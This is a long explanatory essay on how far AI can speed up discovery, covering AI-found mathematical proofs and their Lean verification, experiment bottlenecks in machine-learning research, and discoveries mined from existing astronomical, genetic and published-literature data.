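AI's first notable discoveries in mathematics were objects that a computer could check quickly. In FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, a language model writes short programs, an evaluator runs them and scores their output, and the model tries to improve on the best ones. One of its problems resembles the card game Set, in which players look for three cards that match in a certain way. At most 20 of the game's 81 cards can lie on the table without any such trio, but mathematicians don't know the maximum for versions with many more cards. For a version with 6,561 cards, FunSearch found a collection of 512, beating the previous record of 496. It also produced what DeBardeleben describes as the largest improvement in 20 years to the known lower bound for very large versions.

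AlphaEvolve, its 2025 successor, applied the same kind of loop to a wider set of problems. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs. Anyone can check the result by writing out the algebra.

The 192 records broken in 2026 in the table of large networks are of this kind too. A computer confirms a record by counting the links at each point and the steps between each pair of points. This check doesn't rule out a larger network. If each point has at most three links and no two points are more than two steps apart, the network can have at most 10 points: one point, its three neighbours and two further neighbours for each of those. A network with 10 points does exist, so that record can't be beaten. For most of the larger entries, nobody knows how close the record is to the largest possible size.

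AI systems' scores on mathematics tests have risen quickly. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the test. The later score is for a corrected set, because Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Experts had written the problems and answers carefully, so these errors show that human checking was less reliable than people had assumed. A correct answer also doesn't prove that the reasoning behind it was sound.

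### Proofs and who has checked them

Most mathematical results need an argument that somebody must follow. One exception is a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about *n* points on a flat sheet. He thought the number of pairs exactly one unit apart could grow only slightly faster than *n*, and more slowly than *n*^1.01 or any other fixed power above 1. Disproving this requires describing arrangements with more such pairs and proving how many they have. DeBardeleben reports that OpenAI disproved the conjecture this way. He mentions formal proofs in Lean for ten later OpenAI results but not for this one. OpenAI's models had also helped with other Erdős problems, partly by finding solutions already in print.

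The table gives the position of the largest claims between late November and early December 2026.

| Result | What computers have checked | What outside mathematicians have confirmed | What rests on the word of those who announced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Many have Lean proofs | Researchers are still working through them | That the results without Lean proofs are right |
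| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | A public Lean proof | Less than for the Riemann proof | How the agents found it |
| Alpöge and Buckmaster's Navier–Stokes proof | Incomplete, because a numerical certificate is missing | Nothing yet | The proof itself |
| Alpöge and Claude's Riemann proof | The whole proof, with several checkers | That the theorem is the Riemann hypothesis | How the two divided the work |

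On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering the 372 results it obtained from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of roughly 9%. DeBardeleben notes that the results without Lean proofs may still contain errors. One of the 372 is a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis in which the zeros only have to stay a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can occur. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that this proof "uses a lot of things that people had toyed with" but had not managed to put together. Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis six weeks later, and Keating's first impression was that it works quite differently.

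The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In September OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth flow obeying them can develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite in a finite time. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* describes the solution as a vortex that spirals towards a centre and speeds up as it shrinks. The terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity become enormous but cancel each other out. The proof applies to the equations, not to real water, because water consists of molecules and the equations would stop describing it long before its speed became infinite.

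The Clay Institute's Navier-Stokes problem can be solved by proving either that smooth flows always continue or that some break down. A proof of breakdown may include a smooth outside force that stirs the fluid, and OpenAI's does. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI claims to have proved two of the four official statements, C and D, and does not intend to seek the prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) says the problem has "apparently been settled" and describes the institute's evaluation as deliberately unhurried.

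According to OpenAI's account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, the agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first ones started. By then they had sent one another 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) puts the number of agents at 10,000. If all of them worked throughout, they did about 100 years of non-stop work in total.

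Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show who deserves credit for its ideas. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that others had solved two Millennium problems, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. If the agents drew on such work, their 88 hours would understate how much thinking the proof required.

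Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on 20 November. In a 79-page paper, they claim that a calm fluid can develop a singularity with no outside force. If their proof is correct, it also proves at least one of OpenAI's two statements, because both allow the force to be zero. But Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that a numerical certificate the proof depends on had not yet appeared.

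### What a Lean check establishes

The Riemann proof went through much stricter checking. On 21 November, a day after its release, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they used several proof checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an invalid argument, and ran them on an export of the proof that could not carry malicious code from the original files.

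Lean confirms only that the code proves its stated theorem. Somebody still has to confirm that the theorem is the Riemann hypothesis, because a small error in a definition could make it much easier to prove. Alpöge could use the formal statement already in Mathlib, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. That statement is only a few lines long, so mathematicians can read it even though they can't read the proof's 17 million lines. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

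People used to find formal proofs too laborious for most research. In 2005 Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a week. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, points out that OpenAI released its formal proof, written in Lean, with the ordinary one. GPT-6 Astra had taken 17 hours to write and verify the formal proof.

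Mathematicians still read ordinary proofs much more slowly. Alessandro Maria Masullo also claims a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, in a 900-page draft that he wrote without AI and shared with colleagues months before Alpöge's announcement. Understanding AI reports that they are still working through it. The draft has gaps, which Masullo acknowledged when he released it. A formal proof would have no hidden gaps, but a person or an AI would first have to fill the ones in the draft.

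### Understanding proofs and choosing problems

How fast mathematics advances with AI depends on whether a problem counts as finished when its proof is checked or when mathematicians understand it. The Lean community certified the Riemann proof within a day, but the work of explaining it is open-ended. Alpöge warned that his summary of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense". Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told reporters that the computer's check of the proof does not yet mean he understands it (Head Topics, *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*). Martin Bridson, the president of the Clay Institute, expects real understanding to take long, difficult work.

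For some purposes, it's enough to know that the hypothesis is true. Many published theorems assume it, and a correct proof establishes all of them, even if nobody understands it. Understanding the proof matters more to mathematicians who want to use its methods. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said in March that people prize the problem partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. Mathematicians can't apply such an idea elsewhere until they find it in the proof's 17 million lines.

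Part of that work is shortening the proof, and AI can help. One team has cut it to about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of its original length, according to *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026). If an AI can build on proofs that nobody understands, human understanding may limit only how fast people learn new mathematics, not how fast AI produces it.

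DeBardeleben expects formalisation, independent review, correction and absorption into the mathematical record to become the bottleneck. Of these, formalisation seems the least likely to stay slow, because AI can now do it quickly. Choosing what to work on may be harder to speed up. People had already stated the 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave its agents, as well as the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer contributed a new question, and there is no automatic check for whether a question is worth asking.

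AI may learn to do this as well, since recent forecasts of its progress in mathematics have been much too cautious. For example, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, Tao suggested in October that people and AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2050.

### Why machine-learning research still needs experiments

Machine-learning research also needs no laboratory, but proof plays a much smaller part in it. A researcher who thinks of a better way to train a model can rarely calculate from the code how well the trained model will perform. She has to train it and see, which can take weeks on expensive chips.

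The five researchers interviewed for Forethought in March 2024 considered a company that replaced each employee with 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The copies had their own computing power, so they took none from experiments. Most of the researchers said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run, and one said that experiments were already waiting in a queue. They guessed that this 900-fold increase in cognitive labour would make AI progress 2 to 20 times faster. By Amdahl's law, that would mean that 5% to 50% of the original work had not sped up at all.

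The interviewees expected the largest gains in small experiments, because writing the code often takes longer than running it. But the results of small experiments don't always hold in large ones. One researcher noted that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. A researcher who had tested it only on the small models could have abandoned a method that worked on the large ones. As with the Mertens conjecture, the cases that take little computation may be unrepresentative, and in machine learning there is usually no proof to show whether they are.

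More thinking could still get more out of each experiment. AI researchers could watch every run, stop unpromising ones early and catch mistakes such as testing the wrong question. The interviewees disagreed about how much this would help. One interviewee thought people already choose experiments well and that random variation in the results limits how much better anyone could do. Another believed a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so choosing better could make a large difference. The interviews can't settle this because they covered only five people, drawn from the interviewers' own professional networks, who were guessing about AI systems that did not yet exist.

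### Can thinking replace computing power?

The blog post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses the same kind of average as Jones, giving equal weight to thinking and computing. It holds computing fixed and lets thinking grow without limit. The maximum speed then depends on ρ (rho), which plays the same role as Jones's θ.

| ρ | Greatest possible speed-up of AI software research |
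|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.4 | About 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |

Epoch AI's figure from American manufacturing corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. The post argues that the true value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. Economists usually estimate ρ from small changes in the ratio of workers to equipment, often about twofold, so applying their estimates to a thousandfold increase in thinking is a huge extrapolation. The estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter ones. Better algorithms also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips.

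A sceptic could answer that progress depends on the number of experiments almost as large as the biggest training runs, and that better algorithms don't increase this number. The post replies that the number has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips. If such experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that small experiments would be enough for much faster progress.

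One reader raised a deeper problem with the formula. In a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, who thinks ten times more slowly than usual, someone could apply a ρ of −0.4 and conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers would make progress only a few times faster. That must be wrong, because today's companies already make progress far more than a few times faster than that lone researcher would. The maximum speedup depends on how scarce thinking is at the start, which nobody has measured.

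Early figures from OpenAI show thinking and experiments increasing together. DeBardeleben reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday, and the number of experiments per active experimenter was at a record high. OpenAI had also added computing power, which may explain part of the increase.

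## Discoveries made from data that had already been collected

Outside mathematics and computing, a reasoner who can't run experiments has to work with existing data. Yudkowsky and Soares believe such data often contain answers nobody has noticed, and they cite Einstein as an example of how much a clever person can deduce from very little. Kepler's discovery of the shape of planetary orbits also seems to support their view. More recently, astronomers and biologists have searched old archives with new software, and their results give some idea of how often such searches succeed.

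### Kepler and the orbit of Mars

The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe spent more than 20 years measuring the positions of stars and planets without a telescope. His best measurements were accurate to about two arcminutes. (An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, and the full Moon is about 31 arcminutes wide.) Johannes Kepler came to work for Tycho in 1600 and took over his records of Mars when Tycho died the next year.

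Kepler began with a circular orbit. He placed the Sun to one side of the centre and, on the other side, a point from which Mars would seem to move at a steady rate. After some 70 rounds of calculation, this model gave the planet's direction from the Sun to within about two arcminutes, but it put Mars at the wrong distance. Correcting the distance made some of the directions wrong by eight arcminutes, and Kepler trusted Tycho's measurements enough to reject the circle.

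With older records, Kepler would have had no reason to reject a circular orbit, because ancient astronomers' positions were good only to about ten arcminutes. If errors are random, follow a bell curve and are typically two arcminutes, an observation eight arcminutes from where the circle predicts gives about 11.5 bits of evidence for a theory that gets it right. If the typical error is ten arcminutes, the same observation gives less than half a bit, and an astronomer would need 25 of them to learn as much as Kepler could from one.

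Mars takes 687 days to go round the Sun, so Kepler took pairs of Tycho's observations made 687 days apart, when Mars was back in the same place but the Earth was not. From the different lines of sight he worked out the Earth's orbit and then the distances to Mars, whose orbit turned out to be narrower than a circle by less than half of one percent. He tried an egg shape before settling in 1605 on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus.

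Tycho and his assistant Longomontanus had the same records and did not find the ellipse. Kepler also had Copernicus's idea that the planets go round the Sun, the geometry of ellipses from ancient Greece, and his belief that a force from the Sun pushes the planets along. He was wrong about how the force worked, but the idea led him to measure distances from the Sun itself and to expect Mars to move faster when it was nearer. A computer could now fit an ellipse to Tycho's positions in less than a second, but it would still need positions about as accurate as his, because a circle would fit much less accurate ones just as well.

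New observations later supported the theory. Kepler predicted that Mercury would pass in front of the Sun on 7 November 1631, and Pierre Gassendi saw this happen from Paris, a year after Kepler's death.

### Einstein and the orbit of Mercury

Albert Einstein built general relativity on facts that physicists had known for years. Light travels at the same speed for every observer, and all objects fall equally fast, which Loránd Eötvös had confirmed to about one part in 20 million by 1890. In 1907 Einstein realised that a person in free fall feels no weight, which suggested to him that gravity and acceleration were closely related. To turn this into a theory he needed the mathematics of curved spaces, which nineteenth-century mathematicians had developed. He learned it from 1912 onwards with help from his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician.

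Mercury provided the test. Its orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, by about 575 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is a sixtieth of an arcminute). The pull of the other planets explains about 532 of these, which leaves 43. In November 1915 Einstein showed that his theory adds an extra turn in each orbit of

6π*GM* / (*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)) radians.

Here *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the Sun's mass and *c* the speed of light, while *a* is half the length of the ellipse and *e* measures how stretched it is. For the Sun, *GM*/*c*² is 1.477 kilometres. For Mercury, *a* is 57.9 million kilometres and *e* is 0.206. The extra turn is about a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit, and Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds per century. The formula contains no number that Einstein could have adjusted to get this result.

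The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier had discovered the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit in 1859, using observations that went back to 1697. He attributed it to an unseen planet, Vulcan, close to the Sun. The guess was sensible, because he had already predicted Neptune from similar irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and observers had found it in 1846 within a degree of where he said it would be. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades and never found it. Le Verrier had used the same kind of reasoning and data for both predictions, and telescope searches were needed to show that only the first was right.

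Einstein made mistakes with the data too. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso calculated Mercury's extra turn from an earlier version of the theory and got 18 arcseconds, but he kept that version for two more years. The final theory didn't depend on any measurement made between 1907 and 1915, so a much faster or better reasoner could in principle have finished it in 1907. That reasoner would have started with two centuries of precise astronomy and a good deal of laboratory physics, unlike the AI in the webcam argument.

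### The wait for the eclipse

General relativity also predicts that light bends as it passes the Sun. Astronomers can check this during a total eclipse, when stars near the Sun become visible, and two British expeditions did so in May 1919. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* that this test came eight years after the theory, but that the delay held up no real progress because Mercury's orbit had already shown that Einstein was right.

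General relativity was only three and a half years old when astronomers tested it during the 1919 eclipse. Einstein had first proposed an eclipse test eight years earlier, in 1911, but he did not yet have the correct theory and predicted about half the right amount of bending. German astronomers went to Crimea to try the test in 1914, but the First World War broke out before the eclipse. If they had succeeded, they would probably have found that his prediction was wrong.

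Yudkowsky and Soares have a good case on the main point. The likelihood of a theory does not depend on whether the data came before or after it. Scientists distrust explanations of known facts because a theorist can adjust a theory until it fits, but Einstein's formula left nothing to adjust. He did know the answer while he was choosing between versions of the theory, which weakens the evidence a little. Theorists were also using the theory before the eclipse. Karl Schwarzschild found the solution that now describes black holes within weeks of the final equations, and Einstein applied the theory to the whole universe in 1917.

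The 1919 eclipse added some evidence for Einstein's theory, though less than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest when they say that the result matched the theory precisely. The theory predicted that light would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, against 0.87 if it fell according to Newton's law. One telescope gave 1.98 and another 1.61. A third gave 0.93, but its images were out of focus, and the astronomers set them aside. In 1979 a team remeasured the blurred photographs with a modern machine and got 1.55, so the photographs had contained better evidence than anyone could extract in 1919.

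Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest faster tests, such as observing the effects of black holes or putting clocks on satellites. Both require new measurements that were still decades away in 1915. The eclipse test could wait because existing observations of Mercury's orbit already provided a precise test, but most new theories have no comparable data available.

### The first fast radio burst

*The discovery and significance of fast radio bursts* (Lorimer, McLaughlin and Bailes, 2024) describes a discovery for which the wait mattered more. In 2000 and 2001, astronomers used the Parkes radio telescope in Australia to search for pulsars in the Magellanic Clouds, two small galaxies near ours. Pulsars are collapsed stars that spin and send out regular pulses. The astronomers' software detected signals that repeated at a steady rate, so it would have missed a signal that came only once.

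Duncan Lorimer and Maura McLaughlin had the data searched again for single pulses, using methods that McLaughlin had helped develop for an earlier search that found nothing. An undergraduate, Ash Narkevic, inspected the results as a desktop computer processed the recordings over several months. According to *A bright millisecond radio burst of extragalactic origin* (2007), the survey consisted of 209 observations of 2.3 hours each. The receiver covered 13 patches of sky at once, so the recordings total about 6,250 hours. Narkevic found one burst in them, which lasted less than five thousandths of a second.

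Free electrons in space delay low radio frequencies more than high ones. This burst's lowest recorded frequencies reached Parkes about a third of a second after its highest. The delay gives the number of electrons along the way, called the dispersion measure. It was 375 in astronomers' units, and our galaxy could account for only about a tenth of that. At roughly one electron per cubic metre of space between galaxies, the rest implied a distance of about a billion light years.

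Lorimer's team pointed telescopes at the same place for 90 hours and saw no more bursts. Then Sarah Burke-Spolaor and her colleagues found similar signals that clearly came from near the telescope, and other astronomers began to doubt that Lorimer's burst was real. (In 2015 astronomers traced these local signals to people opening a microwave oven at the observatory while it was still running.) *A search for dispersed radio bursts in archival Parkes Multibeam Pulsar Survey* (2012) reports more of the local signals in another archive but no burst like Lorimer's.

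New data ended the doubts. In 2013 a team using better equipment at Parkes reported four more bursts, and the finer frequency resolution showed that they had the delays expected of signals from deep space. Another burst, detected at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, turned out to repeat, which allowed astronomers to trace it to a distant galaxy in 2017. By 2024 a Canadian telescope, CHIME, was finding about three bursts a day.

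More bursts were already in the archives. Lorimer's team had searched only up to a dispersion measure of 500, and *A new fast radio burst in the datasets containing the Lorimer burst* (2019) reports a second burst in the same recordings at nearly 1,200. *Four New Fast Radio Bursts Discovered in the Parkes 70-cm Pulsar Survey* (2022) reports four in observations from 1991 to 1994. If astronomers had searched all their data in 2007, they would have found half a dozen bursts instead of one. That might have shortened the argument, although the old equipment could not have measured the delays as exactly as newer equipment could.

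| Search of the Magellanic Cloud survey | What it looked for | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Original survey team | Regular pulses | 14 pulsars |
| Lorimer's team, 2007 | Single pulses with dispersion up to 500 | The first fast radio burst |
| Ridley and colleagues, 2013 | Fainter and more dispersed regular pulses, with more computing power | 5 pulsars |
| 2019 search | Single pulses with greater dispersion | A second burst |

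In October 2026, *Discovery of Hidden Extragalactic Pulsars in the Parkes Archival Data* reported pulsars that all the previous searches had missed. About a year of observing has therefore provided discoveries for a quarter of a century. But most of these are familiar kinds of object, and only the burst of 2007 opened a new field.

### Planets and viruses

NASA's Kepler space telescope recorded the brightness of some 150,000 stars for four years to detect the slight dimming when a planet passes in front of its star. In 2017 Christopher Shallue of Google and the astronomer Andrew Vanderburg trained a neural network on about 15,000 possible planet signals that people had labelled. They then applied it to data from 670 stars known to have several planets, looking for signals too weak for the standard software to report. They confirmed two new planets. One was the eighth found around the star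 Kepler-90, giving that star as many known planets as the Sun.

The confirmation needed no new observations of the stars. Shallue and Vanderburg calculated that other explanations, such as a pair of stars eclipsing each other in the background, had a probability below 1%. In 2021 a NASA team used a similar program, ExoMiner, to confirm 301 planets from the existing list of candidates. This method shows that a planet almost certainly exists and how wide it is. Astronomers usually need further measurements of the star to learn the planet's mass.

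The largest set of such discoveries so far comes from genetics. Biologists deposit genetic sequences in public archives, and *Bioinformatics Goes Viral* explains that samples taken for other purposes often contain viruses as contaminants. Serratus, a free computing platform, searches the archives for a gene that nearly all RNA viruses need to copy themselves. It recognises a short stretch of this gene that serves as a barcode. According to *Managing the deluge of newly discovered plant viruses and viroids*, Serratus groups barcodes that are at least 90% identical, so each group corresponds roughly to a species.

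The main search, published in 2022, covered 5.7 million samples and found about 132,000 new RNA viruses, roughly ten times as many as virologists had known before. The computing took 11 days and cost about $24,000. *The International Virus Bioinformatics Meeting 2023* says biologists built the shared archive over 15 years and puts the value of the sequencing at $3.6 billion to $14.9 billion. They had already paid for it to study other things, so finding the viruses added very little to the cost. However, an AI that depended on such finds would need people to keep collecting data.

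A sequence can show that a virus exists, but often not what it infects or whether it causes disease. *A parasite odyssey* describes a virus found in data from human nerve cells. The evidence suggests that the virus lives in *Toxoplasma gondii*, a parasite that infects people, and does not infect people itself. The researchers think it may make the parasite more harmful, but they would need infected cells or animals to test this. Serratus also cannot find viruses that lack the gene it searches for, or whose version of the gene is too different from the known ones.

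### Kosmos

In each of these searches, people decided what to look for. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that makes more of these decisions itself. A scientist gives the system a dataset and a broad question. For up to 12 hours, it runs analyses and literature searches in parallel, stores the results in a shared summary and uses them to choose its next tasks. In an average run, it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers.

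Most of the leading contributors work at Edison Scientific, the company that developed Kosmos, which is a reason for some caution about their claims. They had outside scientists check 102 statements from three Kosmos reports, and 79.4% were judged accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis, but only 57.9% for those that combined several results into an interpretation. Most of the value of a discovery lies in its interpretation. A scientist using Kosmos would therefore still have a good deal of checking to do, some of it in a laboratory.

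The paper presents seven findings. Three repeat results that other scientists had reached but Kosmos had not seen, and Mitchener and colleagues consider the other four new. One of the repeated findings concerns mice whose brains suffer less damage from injury when their bodies cool down. Kosmos analyzed measurements of chemicals in the brains of 17 mice and concluded, as the original team had, that the cooled brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA.

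It then tried to rule out that the brains were making new building blocks from scratch. The data could not settle this because they showed how much of each chemical was present at one moment, not how fast the brains were making it. Two bathtubs can hold the same amount of water while their taps run at different speeds. Newer AI models would probably make fewer errors of interpretation than Kosmos, but they would need another experiment to measure the rate.

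Seven good findings are also weak evidence of how often such a system succeeds, because people chose which findings to publish and several collaborators supplied datasets they already knew contained something interesting. A fairer test would be to give the system a thousand archived datasets picked at random and count the findings that new experiments confirmed.

### How much of astronomy comes from archives

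For the Hubble Space Telescope, it is possible to better estimate what share of papers use data that had already been collected. Hubble has made more than 1.7 million observations, and astronomers have published over 23,000 papers from them, almost 1,100 of those in 2025, according to Reiter (2026), in *Spring 2026 Meeting of the Hubble Space Telescope Users Committee (STUC)*. *The Impact of the MAST Data Archive* (Shaw, Novacescu and colleagues, 2025) classifies a Hubble paper as archival if none of its authors belonged to the team that obtained the observations, and as partly archival if this is true of only some of the data.

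Shaw and colleagues report in their summary that archival Hubble papers now outnumber those by the observing teams by more than three to one. The body of their article gives a ratio of more than two to one, counting partly archival papers. By either ratio, at least two-thirds of Hubble papers use observations that somebody else requested. The share depends on how "archival" is defined. In *Hubble Space Telescope Science Metrics*, Meylan, Madrid and Macchetto (2004) classed only 654 of 1,870 papers from 2000 to 2003 (35%) as archival, although Shaw and colleagues counted most papers as at least partly archival by then.

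The James Webb Space Telescope, which began work in 2022, has had less time than Hubble to build up an archive. *Paper Counts*, from STScI, the institute that runs science operations for both telescopes, lists 762 Webb papers for 2024. Of these, 30% were archival, 14% were partly archival and 55% were by the observing teams. Judged by citations, the archival papers are about as important as the teams' papers. Those from 2023 average 54 citations each, against 58 for the teams' papers.

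Many archival papers use data only a year or two old, and some Hubble data become public as soon as they reach the archive. If Hubble stopped observing, this supply of recent data would end, so these figures don't mean that astronomy could do two-thirds of its work without telescopes. The count of archival papers is too low in one respect, because a team that returns to its own observations after ten years still counts as the observing team. It also leaves out astronomers who searched the archive, found nothing and wrote no paper.

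A telescope that has stopped observing is a better test. NASA and its partners switched off the International Ultraviolet Explorer in 1996, and astronomers have kept publishing papers from its data in the three decades since. STScI Newsletter (2026) reports that yearly citations to papers using its data have hardly fallen since the shutdown. But astronomers often combine the old data with new data. Shaw and colleagues found 2,674 papers that used data from exactly two of the missions in their archive, and 22% of these paired this satellite with Hubble, the most common combination. In these papers, astronomers could learn more from the old measurements because another telescope had kept observing.

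## What can be learned from the published literature, and how far errors limit it

Journals mostly contain conclusions, unlike telescope archives, which contain measurements. A reader can combine these conclusions without going back to the data behind them. *Literature-based discovery* means finding a new hypothesis by connecting published results that no one had put together. AI should have a large advantage over people here, because nobody can read more than a tiny part of the literature. But this method relies on other people's conclusions, many of which are wrong.

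### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Raynaud's syndrome causes attacks in which cold or stress cuts off much of the blood flow to the fingers and toes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes how Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, connected two groups of medical papers in 1986. One group linked Raynaud's to high blood viscosity (thick, slow-flowing blood) and to platelets that clump together too readily. The other linked fish oil to lower viscosity and less clumping. Neither group cited the other. Without doing any experiment, Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. He called such connections "undiscovered public knowledge", because anyone could have read both halves.

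His method is known as the A-B-C model:

1. Choose a problem, C, such as Raynaud's syndrome, and collect the papers about it.
2. List the terms, B, that appear in those papers, such as "blood viscosity".
3. Collect papers about each B and list the possible treatments, A, that appear in them.
4. Discard every A that some paper has already connected with C.
5. Rank the rest, for example by how many B terms link them to C, and read the papers behind the best ones.

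This is called open discovery. Closed discovery starts with both A and C and looks only for the terms that link them. *Make Literature-Based Discovery Great Again through Reproducible Pipelines* (2025) repeats closed discovery for Swanson's case, using only the titles of papers and leaving out any that covered both subjects. The Raynaud's titles contained 4,554 different words and two-word phrases, and the fish oil titles contained 1,059. Only 27 appeared in both lists, including "blood viscosity", "platelet aggregation" and "vascular reactivity", which Swanson had found by reading.

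Closed discovery is much easier because somebody has already picked the right pair. If Raynaud's led to 1,000 B terms, and each of those led to 1,000 substances, an open search would have a million paths. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out that most of these paths are meaningless. A shared term also doesn't show whether fish oil raises or lowers viscosity, so a program needs to work with the claims in the papers, not just the words.

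In a trial published in 1989, Ralph DiGiacomo and his colleagues gave 32 patients with Raynaud's either fish oil or olive oil for 12 weeks and tested how they reacted to cold. Among patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, 5 of the 11 on fish oil stopped having attacks during the tests, compared with 1 of the 9 on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not improve. *Scientometric analysis and knowledge mapping of literature-based discovery (1986-2020)* (2020) describes the trial as verifying Swanson's hypothesis. That is too strong, because even if fish oil made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 12% of the time.

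*Towards an explanatory and computational theory of scientific discovery* (2009) lists several of Swanson's later proposals, including one from 1988 that connected magnesium with migraine. He found eleven indirect links between the two. For example, magnesium relaxes blood vessels and suppresses a wave of electrical silence that spreads across the brain in some migraines. Two trials in 1996 had conflicting results. In one, with 81 patients, attacks became 42% less frequent on magnesium and 16% less frequent on a placebo. In the other, with 69 patients, magnesium did no better than the placebo. American neurologists later rated magnesium "probably effective". Swanson's reading produced two reasonable hypotheses, but trials in patients were needed to show how well either treatment worked.

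### Why the usual test flatters these systems

Two famous cases don't show how often the method works. Developers usually measure this by giving the system only papers published up to a certain date, such as 2010. The system proposes connections, and the developers count how many appear in later papers.

A high score can be misleading. A later paper may mention two terms together because it found no connection between them, or because it reported a false one. Scientists also keep studying popular subjects, so a program can score well by pairing well-known genes with well-known diseases. A language model's training data may include the papers that the test is supposed to hide. Many developers also test their systems on Swanson's own cases, whose answers they know. The test can also understate a program's ability, because it counts a good idea as wrong if nobody has looked into it yet.

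A fairer test is to ask about something that a laboratory has discovered but not published. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test of the AI co-scientist, a Google system in which several AI agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. The question concerned cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria. A cf-PICI builds its own protein shell but lacks the tail it needs to enter a cell. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, have tails but usually infect only one species. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London wanted to know why identical cf-PICIs turn up in many species, and found that the shells pick up tails from many different phages.

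The co-scientist produced five hypotheses, and its top-ranked one was that the shells interact with a wide range of phage tails. According to *Google’s AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* (Dolan, 2025), it took days, while the Imperial group had worked on the problem for about a decade.

Part of the answer had already been published, however. The title of a 2023 paper from the same group said that these elements steal phage tails to spread in nature, and the co-scientist had access to that paper. Penadés told *New Scientist* that everything had been published, but in separate pieces. The remaining step was to suppose that the tails could come from phages of other species. In Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, Penadés is quoted as saying that his group deliberately set the AI a question they had already explored.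 This made its task easier, because it didn't have to find out which question was worth asking. The experiments that showed its hypothesis was right had also already been done.

### A drug for liver scarring

Gary Peltz, a professor at Stanford University, used the co-scientist on an unanswered question about liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in a damaged liver. He asked the system how fibrosis might involve the epigenome, the chemical marks and packaging that help control which genes a cell uses. The system proposed drugs against three targets. Peltz chose two more from the literature, and his laboratory tested all five on tiny liver-like structures grown from human stem cells.

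*AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports that drugs against two of the AI's three targets reduced scarring without poisoning the cells. The drug against the third was toxic and did not reduce scarring. The drugs against Peltz's two targets did not reduce scarring either. This is a good result for the AI, but the sample is very small. If exactly two of the five targets work, someone who picks three at random has a 30% chance of including both.

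The best candidate was vorinostat, an approved cancer drug. Peltz searched the medical database PubMed and found more than 180,000 papers on liver fibrosis, of which only seven mentioned vorinostat. Dolan reports that four of these had nothing to do with fibrosis and one only listed the drug in a table, so two had directly studied the drug's effect on fibrosis.

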